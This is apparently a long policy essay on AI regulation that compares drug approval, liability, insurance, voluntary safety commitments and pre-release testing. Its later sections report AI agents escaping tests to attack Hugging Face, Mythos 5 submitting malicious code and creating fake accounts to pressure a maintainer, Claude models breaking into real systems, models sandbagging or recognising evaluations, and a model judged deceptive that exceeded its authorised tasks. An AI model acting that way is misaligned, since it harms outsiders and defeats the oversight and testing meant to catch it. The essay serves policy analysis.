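Economists have studied approval most closely in medicine. US companies already had to show that a new drug was safe when a 1962 law required them to prove that it also worked. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published the classic critique of that law. Companies had introduced more than 40 new drugs a year between 1951 and 1962, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman used data from the earlier years to model how the number of new drugs varied with the size of the market. The model did not predict such a drop, so he attributed the gap to the law.

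He then used sales data to estimate what patients lost by not having the missing drugs, and compared this with the money they saved by not buying useless ones. He calculated that the law's net cost to consumers was equal to a 5 to 10 percent tax on their drug purchases.

In a before-and-after comparison, the effects of other changes can be mistaken for the effects of a law. So in 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which had no equivalent law. Between the early and late 1960s, new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. American regulation probably caused a good part of the American decline, though not all of it.

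Peltzman also judged a drug's value largely by whether doctors kept prescribing it. This seems to overstate the value of some drugs, since the government's review of some 3,400 drugs approved before 1962 found about 1,050 of them ineffective.

Later work measured the effects of delay more directly. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for faster reviews. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that quicker access had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn as unsafe had caused the loss of at most 56,000. But Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before the new review deadlines were considerably more likely than others to be withdrawn for safety reasons.

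The best-known success of drug approval is the refusal by Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, to approve thalidomide for sale in the United States. The drug caused severe malformations in more than 10,000 babies worldwide, but only 17 such births were recorded in the United States, mostly after doctors had handed out trial samples. Kelsey was using the safety law of 1938, however, while Peltzman was attacking the later requirement to prove that drugs work.

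Nobody proposes making OpenAI prove that a chatbot is useful, and the trials that establish a drug's benefits account for much of the delay in drug approval. A safety check lasting a few weeks would resemble Kelsey's review more than the system Peltzman studied.

His strongest point does apply to AI, because it concerns officials more than drugs. A regulator who approves a disastrous drug becomes notorious, but one who delays a good drug is less likely to be blamed, because nobody can name the patients who died waiting for it. Officials licensing AI models would face the same temptation to say no. The harm from a delay would depend on what the model could do, and would be large for a model that speeds up medical research.

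### Leaving it to the courts

Liability lets companies choose their own precautions and charges them for the damage they cause, so no official needs to know in advance which test or safeguard is best. In a negligence case, the victim must prove that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Under strict liability, the victim does not have to prove carelessness. If a company expects to pay for all the harm it causes, it should keep spending on safety until another dollar prevents less than a dollar of damage.

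American states began applying existing law to OpenAI in 2026. Florida filed the first state lawsuit against the company on 1 June. The suit also names Sam Altman personally and relies on consumer-protection law, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of hiding known dangers, especially to children.

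In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. According to the Iowa Attorney General (2026), an Iowa-led group of 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to stop the tests that led to the attack until it showed that it could run them responsibly. The attorneys general relied on existing law, yet their demand closely resembled a duty to prove safety.

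At least eight states sued OpenAI in October. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the states alleged that ChatGPT had coached people towards suicide and violence, and that OpenAI had misled the public about its safety testing. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children, and that its review of misaligned models had found nothing close to the July incident.

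California's suit in November is the best test of whether ordinary law can cover frontier development. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* applies general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance to an experiment on unreleased models. It alleges that hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of this only when Hugging Face told it. No customer was misusing a product, so the case is hard to reconcile with the claim that harm comes from uses. But if California wins, it will have shown that existing law covers much more than uses.

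The complaint also illustrates how little a prosecutor may know. It alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. A law requiring prompt reports of such incidents would have given the state this information without subpoenas.

In California's case against OpenAI, an order to change how the company tests its models may matter more than the financial penalties. The state wants $2,500 for each proven violation, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). If a court counted only 80 violations, the total would be $200,000, a very small sum for OpenAI, though a court could count them very differently.

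Fortune also reports that Meta agreed in August to an $18 billion settlement over harm to young users of Facebook and Instagram. Existing law can therefore impose a penalty that is significant even for a very large company. But most of the states did not sue Meta until 2023, after the children in those cases had been using the platforms for years.

The argument that existing law is enough also depends on governments being willing to enforce that law. The Action Plan told officials to review Federal Trade Commission investigations begun under President Biden for theories of liability that might burden AI innovation. If a government discourages agencies from applying existing law, it can't reasonably tell the public to rely on that law.

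### When a company cannot pay

Liability works badly when a company could cause more damage than it can pay for. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. Suppose a developer with $100 billion in assets has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $2 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $2 billion a year, but the company can lose only what it owns, so its own expected loss is $100 million a year. It has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention.

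*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) proposes compulsory insurance as a remedy. An insurer that must pay for a catastrophe has reason to inspect the developer, charge more for risky conduct, require safeguards or refuse cover. The developer then pays some of the cost of an unlikely disaster every year through its premiums.

Insurance can also make people careless, because someone else will pay. Trout expects insurers to do more good than harm only under certain conditions, and thinks insurance is most promising for catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than the policyholder. Market pressure is weakest there, and founders are especially prone to optimism. A broad requirement to hold some insurance would achieve little. Trout prefers a narrow requirement that makes a few major developers insure against catastrophes, ideally through a single mutual like the one Dattani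 proposes. A developer could not meet this requirement through an insurer that it alone owned. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though the company did not fund the research.

Nuclear power provides a precedent. American law has required reactor operators to have insurance since 1957. Each large plant now carries about $500 million of private cover, and after a serious accident all the operators would contribute to a shared fund, bringing the total to roughly $16 billion. The law caps the industry's liability at that total, so the public carries the risk of any greater losses. AI insurance would probably need a limit too, since no insurer could pay for a pandemic.

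Insurance against catastrophes caused by frontier models would also be hard to price. Insurers can learn from thousands of car crashes, but no frontier model has caused a catastrophe, so they would have to rely on inspections and expert judgment, much as a regulator would. Compulsory insurance may be better than a licence, but it is still a special rule for frontier developers, so anyone who supports it can no longer claim that existing law is enough.

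### The cost of waiting

Supporters of early rules reply that waiting also does harm, which is the other half of the evidence dilemma behind SB 53. That harm may be as hard to see as the harm from delaying a drug. Waiting also doesn't automatically produce evidence. If companies don't have to report near misses, legislators may know little more in five years than they do now. This reply is strongest for reporting and inspection, which impose little burden and produce the evidence both camps say they want. It is much weaker for licensing, which could delay many useful models to stop one dangerous one.

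Records that companies and governments already have, or could easily start keeping, could settle some of the dispute. Developers could separate what they spend because of the AI Act from what they would have spent anyway. Researchers could compare the European and American release dates of models launched since August 2025 and ask which law, if any, explains each gap. If delays were rare and new frontier developers kept appearing in Europe and California, the arguments about cost and capture would be much weaker.

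The lawsuits will also test the argument for relying on existing law. That argument would be much stronger if courts dealt with the Hugging Face attack within a year or so and made OpenAI change its practices. It would be weaker if the lawsuits dragged on while similar incidents continued, or if judges decided that nuisance law does not cover an AI experiment. It would also help to have a full record of incidents, including whether anyone noticed the danger beforehand and had the legal power to act on it.

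Such a record cannot settle how much a society should give up to avoid a disaster that has never happened. Peltzman could at least count the drugs introduced before and after 1962. For the worst risks from AI, both sides are still arguing from estimates, and a few years without a disaster would be consistent with either view.

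## Do companies keep voluntary promises?

Promises are easier to study than disasters that have not happened, because researchers can look for evidence that a company kept each commitment and tally the results. Several groups have done this for the AI codes. They mostly agree on which companies do best, but none could inspect a company from the inside, so their scores depend heavily on what companies chose to publish.

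### Sixteen companies, thirty questions

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories of the White House commitments. They split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats, and searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024. Two team members independently scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

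The average company scored 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, ahead of Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had signed only about five months before the cut-off. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45. Two extra months can't explain much of that gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises suited the first group's existing business better.

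| Promise | Average score | Behind the average |
|---|---|---|
| Label AI-generated images and sound | 92% | Companies that make no such content passed automatically; the eight that do averaged 84% |
| Report on new models | 64% | All 16 described their models' abilities, but only five published safety evaluations |
| Study harm to society | 55% | The wording was so vague that modest steps earned points |
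| Share information | 53% | All 16 belonged to a government-run consortium; only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the government |
| Test for dangerous abilities | 35% | Seven companies documented internal red-teaming |
| Tackle major problems such as climate change | 35% | No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Reward people who find flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
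| Protect unreleased weights | 17% or 23% | The study's abstract gives the lower figure and its results table the higher; the gap matches counting Palantir as 0% or 100% |

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept a promise, and only one of the eight promises committed companies to publishing anything. Nine companies got no credit for testing their models internally, although it is unlikely that nine large technology companies released AI products without testing them. Security is even harder to judge from public evidence, because companies have good reasons not to describe their protections. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each disclosed enough to earn two of the three security points, so others could probably have disclosed more.

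The scores can also overstate how well a company keeps its promises. Meta's work with two child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The study had no baseline, so the scores can't show whether the promises changed what companies did.

The most informative result is for the one promise that required companies to publish information. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps them sell the models, but 11 published no qualifying safety evaluations. Not publishing is closer to a real failure for this promise than for the others, although some of the 11 could argue that their models were not powerful enough to be covered.

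### Frameworks and grades

By a simple count of documents, compliance with the Seoul commitments looks encouraging. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes frameworks from at least eleven companies. Some of these, such as Cohere, Naver and Magic, are much smaller than OpenAI or Google.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, applied a harder test in its Seoul Commitment Tracker. It checked whether the 16 original signatories had met every component of their promise by the February 2025 deadline, so a company that omitted one component failed, as did one that had done nothing. It found that most had failed, including Mistral, Meta and xAI. Meta and xAI had both published something by then, but xAI's document was a draft. xAI said it would finish the draft within three months but took about six. The Midas Project credited many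 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with addressing the serious risks that experts had warned about, such as biological weapons and deceptive models.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has a broader scope. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Five of the companies also answered a survey. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each and Meta with a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

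The experts chose their own weights for the indicators, and their individual grades are confidential, so a reader can't work out why a company got a C rather than a B. The institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, had to assume that companies' official reports were truthful. Its experts also graded matters that the codes don't cover, such as military work, so a low grade doesn't prove that a company broke a promise.

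OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead both this index and the White House study. This is some evidence that the scores measure something real, but under both methods companies score better if they have enough staff to write a lot of documents. Signing a code is a poor guide to a company's grade. Mistral signed the Seoul commitments and the European code but came last. In July 2026, 17 months after the Seoul deadline, the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral and Z.ai, another original signatory, to publish a full framework.

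### Late reports and rewritten pledges

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the developer's description of a model's abilities, limits and test results. The public could already use the model, but Google said the release was experimental and the card would come with general availability. A six-page card appeared about three weeks later, and critics complained that it contained little about dangerous abilities. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promises. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), had examined the model.

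Google had a technical defence, because neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments set a deadline for publishing a safety report. But such a report is much less useful three weeks after release, when people have already decided whether to rely on the model.

OpenAI published no such report when it released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, though it published some safety results the following month. A spokesperson said that GPT-4.1 didn't need a report because it was not a frontier model. OpenAI was probably right under the White House wording, which covered only models more powerful than those already available, because it already had stronger reasoning models. Still, if companies decide which models a promise covers, they can exclude models from it without breaking it.

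Anthropic's original safety framework, from 2023, committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped the company's commitment to pause alone. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would not help anyone if competitors carried on. The new version did add regular risk reports, and METR later reviewed one of them.

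Kaplan's argument is serious, since a pause by a careful company could leave the frontier to careless ones. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023, and the Seoul text made no exception for competitors. Anthropic did explain its change publicly, as that text required, so it arguably stayed within the code while dropping its strongest commitment.

The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI announces the change and judges that it would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the findings as a sign that the voluntary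 system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

In January 2026, SB 53 made some of these promises legal duties for large developers. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document that matches its practices to Californian and European law, and noted that its main framework also includes practices the law doesn't require. As a result, it is now harder to tell whether a company is keeping a voluntary promise or obeying the law.

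### The pauses of 2026

According to the Future of Life Institute, by July 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the idea of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if well-funded rivals in several countries stopped at the same time. Within five months, both had slowed down without waiting for their rivals to stop.

| Date | Decision | Stated reason | Extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Possible "Critical" hacking ability; the attack on Hugging Face | About two weeks for the paused training |
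| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access | 11 days |
| Reported 28 September | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | It fell short of company standards in alignment tests | A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November |
| 30 November | Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model | Time to improve security and alignment | At least six weeks; smaller-scale research continues |

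These are real sacrifices in a fiercely competitive market, and they are evidence that companies sometimes put safety before speed. But a voluntary code may not have caused them.

OpenAI's Astra model offers the strongest case that a voluntary code influenced a company's behaviour. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that on 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model's hacking abilities reached the "critical" threshold in its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. By 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, further tests had convinced the company that Astra met the threshold, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. That rating required stronger safeguards. OpenAI had written down a threshold, tested against it, slowed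 down and added protections, which is roughly the procedure that companies had promised in Seoul.

But OpenAI also faced other pressures to pause. Its 18 August announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, gave both the threshold and the Hugging Face attack as reasons. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, also linked the pause to the model's escape. State attorneys general had told the company to stop the tests that led to the attack. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, added resignations, public warnings from former researchers and a shortage of computing power so acute that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Postponing a training run is a smaller sacrifice for a company that is already short of chips.

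OpenAI was also rewriting its safety rules during the August pause, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The framework probably explains why OpenAI slowed Astra before releasing it, but the wider halt in training looks more like a reaction to the attack.

An incident also triggered the September pause, which OpenAI later described in *Managing frontier AI risk*. During the pause, the company argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

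OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 is harder to interpret. According to Reuters, OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model had missed the company's standards, and the Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. Internal standards clearly mattered, but OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, because customers would not want an agent that lies and exceeds its instructions.

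Anthropic's delay is the case that least fits the theory that codes drive such decisions. Dario Amodei announced it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and said no incident had prompted it. The company had already dropped its promise to pause alone, and nine months earlier it had said that unilateral pauses made little sense. The delay went beyond what its framework appeared to require. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Politics may also have played a part, since voters had just elected a Congress more likely to regulate AI and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating both companies.

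### What happened in the chemical industry

Economists have much better data on an older voluntary code. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. In 1989 the industry's main US trade association created a code called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. The code contained more than 100 management practices but no limits on pollution. Companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress, much as AI developers do under their safety frameworks. A decade later the association had not expelled any member for failing to follow the code.

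In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the code reduced pollution. Their data came from the toxic emissions reports that American law requires from factories, and covered 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted for far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. Each plant's score was its actual emissions minus an estimate of what a plant of its size would normally emit in its branch of the industry that year. They then compared how quickly members and non-members improved.

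Companies that joined the code improved no faster than comparable companies. They had been dirtier to begin with, and in the simpler analysis they improved more slowly. That difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between individual companies, so the safer conclusion is that the code brought no measurable benefit. King and Lenox also warned that members might have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier.

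The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. Without data on non-members, the association could easily have credited its code for the drop. The studies of AI companies have no comparison group and no equivalent of the emissions data.

In a later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for the fact that companies choose whether to join. They used factors that influenced membership but should not have affected a plant's pollution directly, such as whether its owner had belonged to the association before the code existed. They estimated that members' plants polluted 15.9 percent more than they would have otherwise. But in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) found that the code reduced accidents. They estimated the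 reduction at about three accidents a year per 100 plants with one method and 0.66 with another, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

A plausible explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its workers, while most of the harm from routine pollution falls on the neighbours. If so, AI companies are likely to be better at containing their own agents, whose escapes would lead to lawsuits and lost customers, than at preventing misuse by strangers.

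The association responded to its critics by adding outside checks. A defender of the programme said in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included third-party verification. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that the reforms, which included a system for disciplining members, seemed to have helped.

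Certification became mandatory in 2005, and studies of its effects are less encouraging. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no statistically significant effect on accidents.

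Barnett and King found that the code did protect reputations by reducing the damage that one member's troubles caused the rest of the industry. This helps the companies, but it may also weaken the public pressure that is supposed to make a voluntary code work.

### Which promises hold

Companies are most likely to keep promises that also help their business, such as describing a new model's abilities. They are less likely to keep promises to publish safety information, but outsiders can notice a missing document and complain until it appears, as they did with Gemini. There is too little public information about security to tell whether most companies have kept their promises on it.

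Promises to stop have been the least durable. Four leading developers weakened them as competition grew, before any of the four had publicly faced a long halt. The pauses of 2026 suggest companies will still accept a delay of days or weeks, especially after an accident of their own, but none tested whether a company would give up a valuable model for a year while its rivals carried on.

Better drafting would help. Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments state what evidence would count as success, and that companies report on their progress, for example six months after signing. These changes would have settled much of the argument about Gemini's late model card, but they would not make companies keep promises that are expensive to fulfil.

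The auditors that six companies have agreed to hire by 31 December could do more if they measure results rather than management practices. A chemical company could follow every management practice in Responsible Care and still pollute heavily, and an AI company could have an excellent safety committee and a badly contained model. Somebody also has to act on bad results. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the nuclear industry's inspection body, which twice passed its own findings on a member to the federal regulator. In one case, the regulator ordered a shutdown.

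## Can tests before release show whether a model is dangerous?

Tests reveal a model's dangerous abilities only if testers find a way to draw them out. If a model breaks into a well-defended practice network, testers know it can do so, but if it fails, they know only that it failed with the tools, instructions and number of attempts it was given. The case for government approval depends heavily on how far such a failure can be trusted as evidence that a model is safe.

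### How a capability test works

Testers start from a threat. Suppose they worry that a criminal with little training could use a model to break into a hospital's network. They would go through roughly these steps:

1. They split the attack into stages, such as finding a weak point, getting in and reaching the computers that matter, and ask which stages the criminal could not manage alone.
2. They build tasks that stand in for those stages. The usual task in cybersecurity is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model must retrieve a protected piece of data (the "flag") from a simulated network.
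3. They try to get the model's best performance, which testers call elicitation. They give it software tools, good instructions and many attempts.
4. They compare the results with a threshold that somebody fixed beforehand, ideally leaving a margin for whatever the tests missed.
5. Somebody decides whether to release the model, restrict it, add safeguards or keep testing.

The tasks only roughly approximate the real threat. A practice network can always be broken into, but a real hospital's network may not be, and its staff may notice an intruder. Testers can't responsibly stage a real biological attack, so they use written questions, harmless laboratory work or "uplift" trials, which compare people using the model with people using only the internet.

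Anthropic ran an uplift trial before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, asking people to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the model's system card, people with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and people who also had Opus 4 scored 63 percent. Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous, but it thought the result was too close to its threshold to rule that out, so it released Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than its earlier models. This is a good example of a test informing a decision, although Anthropic chose the threshold, ran the trial and made the decision itself.

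### Why a poor result may mean a poor test

Suppose a model can complete a particular break-in 5 percent of the time. A tester who tries once will probably see it fail, but a real attacker can often try 50 times and may need only one success. The chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 percent.

Testers can also mistake a refusal for an inability. If a model declines to write an exploit, the tester learns something about its safeguards but little about what it could do after a jailbreak. Developers therefore frequently give CAISI, the US testing body, models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

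Models might also hide an ability on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Jordan Taylor and colleagues at UK AISI had one team fine-tune five models, some of them to underperform deliberately. A second team tried to identify the sandbagging models but could not do so reliably. Studying the models' answers failed because the first team had trained the sandbagging models to imitate a weaker model. A little further training, even on a single correct example of the task, restored their full performance. But it sometimes improved the others too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

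That ambiguity matters less to a regulator who only wants to know what a model can do. But the regulator would need permission to train the model, which is much more access than being able to chat with it.

### From Bletchley to CAISI

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, a group of governments and leading developers agreed that governments should help test the next generation of models before and after release. The agreement was not legally binding, and it did not set out what would happen if a model did badly in those tests.

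Disputes about access began almost immediately. In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that companies wanted to know more about the tests UK AISI was running and how long they would take. In April, Politico reported that OpenAI and Meta had not given the institute their forthcoming models to test before release, and that Anthropic had released new models in March without this testing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-release testing was a nice idea but very difficult to carry out.

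In November 2024, the British and American institutes published their first joint evaluation, of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Before the model's release, they had tested its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, as well as its safeguards. The American testers used publicly known jailbreaks and got past the built-in safeguards in most cases. The model had been on sale for four weeks when the institutes published these results. A joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1 followed in December. The model solved three cryptography challenges that none of the comparison models had solved.

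The American programme continued after the change of government in 2025, with a new name, CAISI, and new priorities. It renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect those priorities, MeriTalk reported, and in May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased, according to NIST, which houses it. Officials from across the government can take part in evaluations, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

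That is far more access than UK AISI had in early 2024. But the number of evaluations doesn't show how many found something serious, or how often a developer changed its plans as a result. NIST describes the benefits as shared information, "voluntary product improvements" and a better understanding of AI within government.

Comparing models is easier than certifying them, because testers can give every model the same tasks without deciding how much of a dangerous ability is too much. For example, UK AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier.

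### The incidents of summer 2026

UK AISI's best-known evaluation is now a cybersecurity challenge that went wrong. UK AISI ran it 122 times on several models in July 2026. The testers gave the models internet access and disabled some safety filters to find the limits of what they could do, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. In ten of the runs, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

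Mythos 5 was responsible for most of this. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of the model's 43 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI (2026) calls this an attempted supply-chain attack (an attack that reaches its victims through software they already trust).

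The activity lasted from 25 to 28 July, according to the technical report that Willison (2026) quotes, and did no harm that the institute knows of. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers on the last day and contained the incident within about an hour. Out-Law noted that the testers had not explicitly told the agents what they must not do online. The evaluation does not appear to have changed the release of any model, but it led UK AISI to stop providing internet access by default in its cyber tests.

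On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three similar incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests built by an outside partner. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Staff found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR, after a first search of roughly 141,000 transcripts had missed it. They then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as severe.

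Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, after the break-in but before the company knew about it. A government that examined the model on its release date would therefore have been too late to prevent the break-in. The models behind July's attack on Hugging Face were also unreleased at the time.

A test timed at release can come too late, because an agent with tools and a network connection can harm outsiders while its developer is still finding out what it can do. When unfinished models could only produce text, it was reasonable to assume they could do little harm before customers got them. Some models also never reach customers but are used for work inside the company. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers an internal "Model 2" that was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5.

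The incidents also exposed a conflict within testing. Elicitation works best when testers remove safeguards and provide powerful tools, but an escape would also do the most damage under those conditions.

### What the bad behaviour meant

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) summarises a critic who says Anthropic first wrote to Congress that the misconfiguration explained its incidents better than misaligned goals did, and later walked the letter back. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

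The second explanation has better support. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the UK AISI test in simulated copies of the original setting. Mythos 5 often used unsound arguments to conclude that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

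Testers have often discounted bad behaviour when a model seemed to treat a test scenario as unreal. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting it as important evidence anyway. They are right, because a model that too readily treats situations as simulated will be most dangerous when they are real.

### Models that recognise a test

Regulators may worry more about the opposite error, where a test makes a model look safer than it is. A model that detects signs of a test might behave well for the testers and worse for everyone else.

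Joe Needham and colleagues measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) by asking models which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Models have improved greatly since then. Bengio and colleagues wrote in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, and that dangerous abilities could go undetected as a result. In its August risk report, Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

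Researchers can partly correct for a model's ability to recognise tests. In 2025 Anthropic found patterns of activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with recognising a test. When it suppressed some of them, the model misbehaved more often in some tests, which suggests that its good behaviour had depended partly on recognising possible tests. This method requires access to the model's internals, so an outside tester can use it only if the developer cooperates.

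### Too little time, too few questions

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week with its o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. Testing for only 20 business days, the minimum the EU code suggests for most evaluations, would have missed those abilities.

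More time would not solve the problem of rare behaviour. If a model does something disastrous once in every 1,000 runs, testers who run it 122 times, as UK AISI did in its challenge, have about an 11 percent chance of seeing it. If they see nothing, they can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the rate is below about 2.4 percent. A model doing a million similar tasks a day could still fail nearly 24,000 times a day.

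The wording of a question also affects the result. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites work by Stanovsky and colleagues in which minor changes of phrasing made leading models switch between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5 to 20 percent of the time. Levy and Perl think this "definitively proves" that certification based on benchmarks can pass unsafe systems. The finding is a good reason not to set a pass mark using one wording of each question, but it is a weaker objection to testing that tries hundreds of wordings.

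Levy and Perl's proposal borrows from aviation, where a safety-critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours. An authority would set an acceptable failure rate and the conditions where it applies, and a statistical test would estimate whether the system met it. Showing such a low rate by simple sampling would take about three billion runs without a failure. Their method needs far fewer because it assumes that the system's confidence scores follow a known distribution, which they admit is not always true. They demonstrate it on an automatic braking system. Because the method measures random errors, it would help much less with a frontier model, where malicious users will search for a request that makes it fail.

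Finally, a model's abilities can grow after the test. In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues reviewed techniques that improve a trained model, such as better prompting and access to tools. Most improved performance as much as training with at least five times more computing power would have, usually for less than 1 percent of the original training cost. A test result can therefore become outdated even if the model's weights stay the same.

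### What METR could and could not judge

Outside reviewers can examine a developer's whole argument that its models are safe, including evidence that no single test provides. METR has done this several times for Anthropic in 2026, with different levels of access.

| Published | Risk reviewed | What METR could see | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May | AI automating research; Opus 4.6 and weaker models | The report and some non-public material | Risk very low, but the report's evidence was inadequate |
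| 20 October | Misaligned models, as of mid-July | The internal version of the report | Risk probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited |
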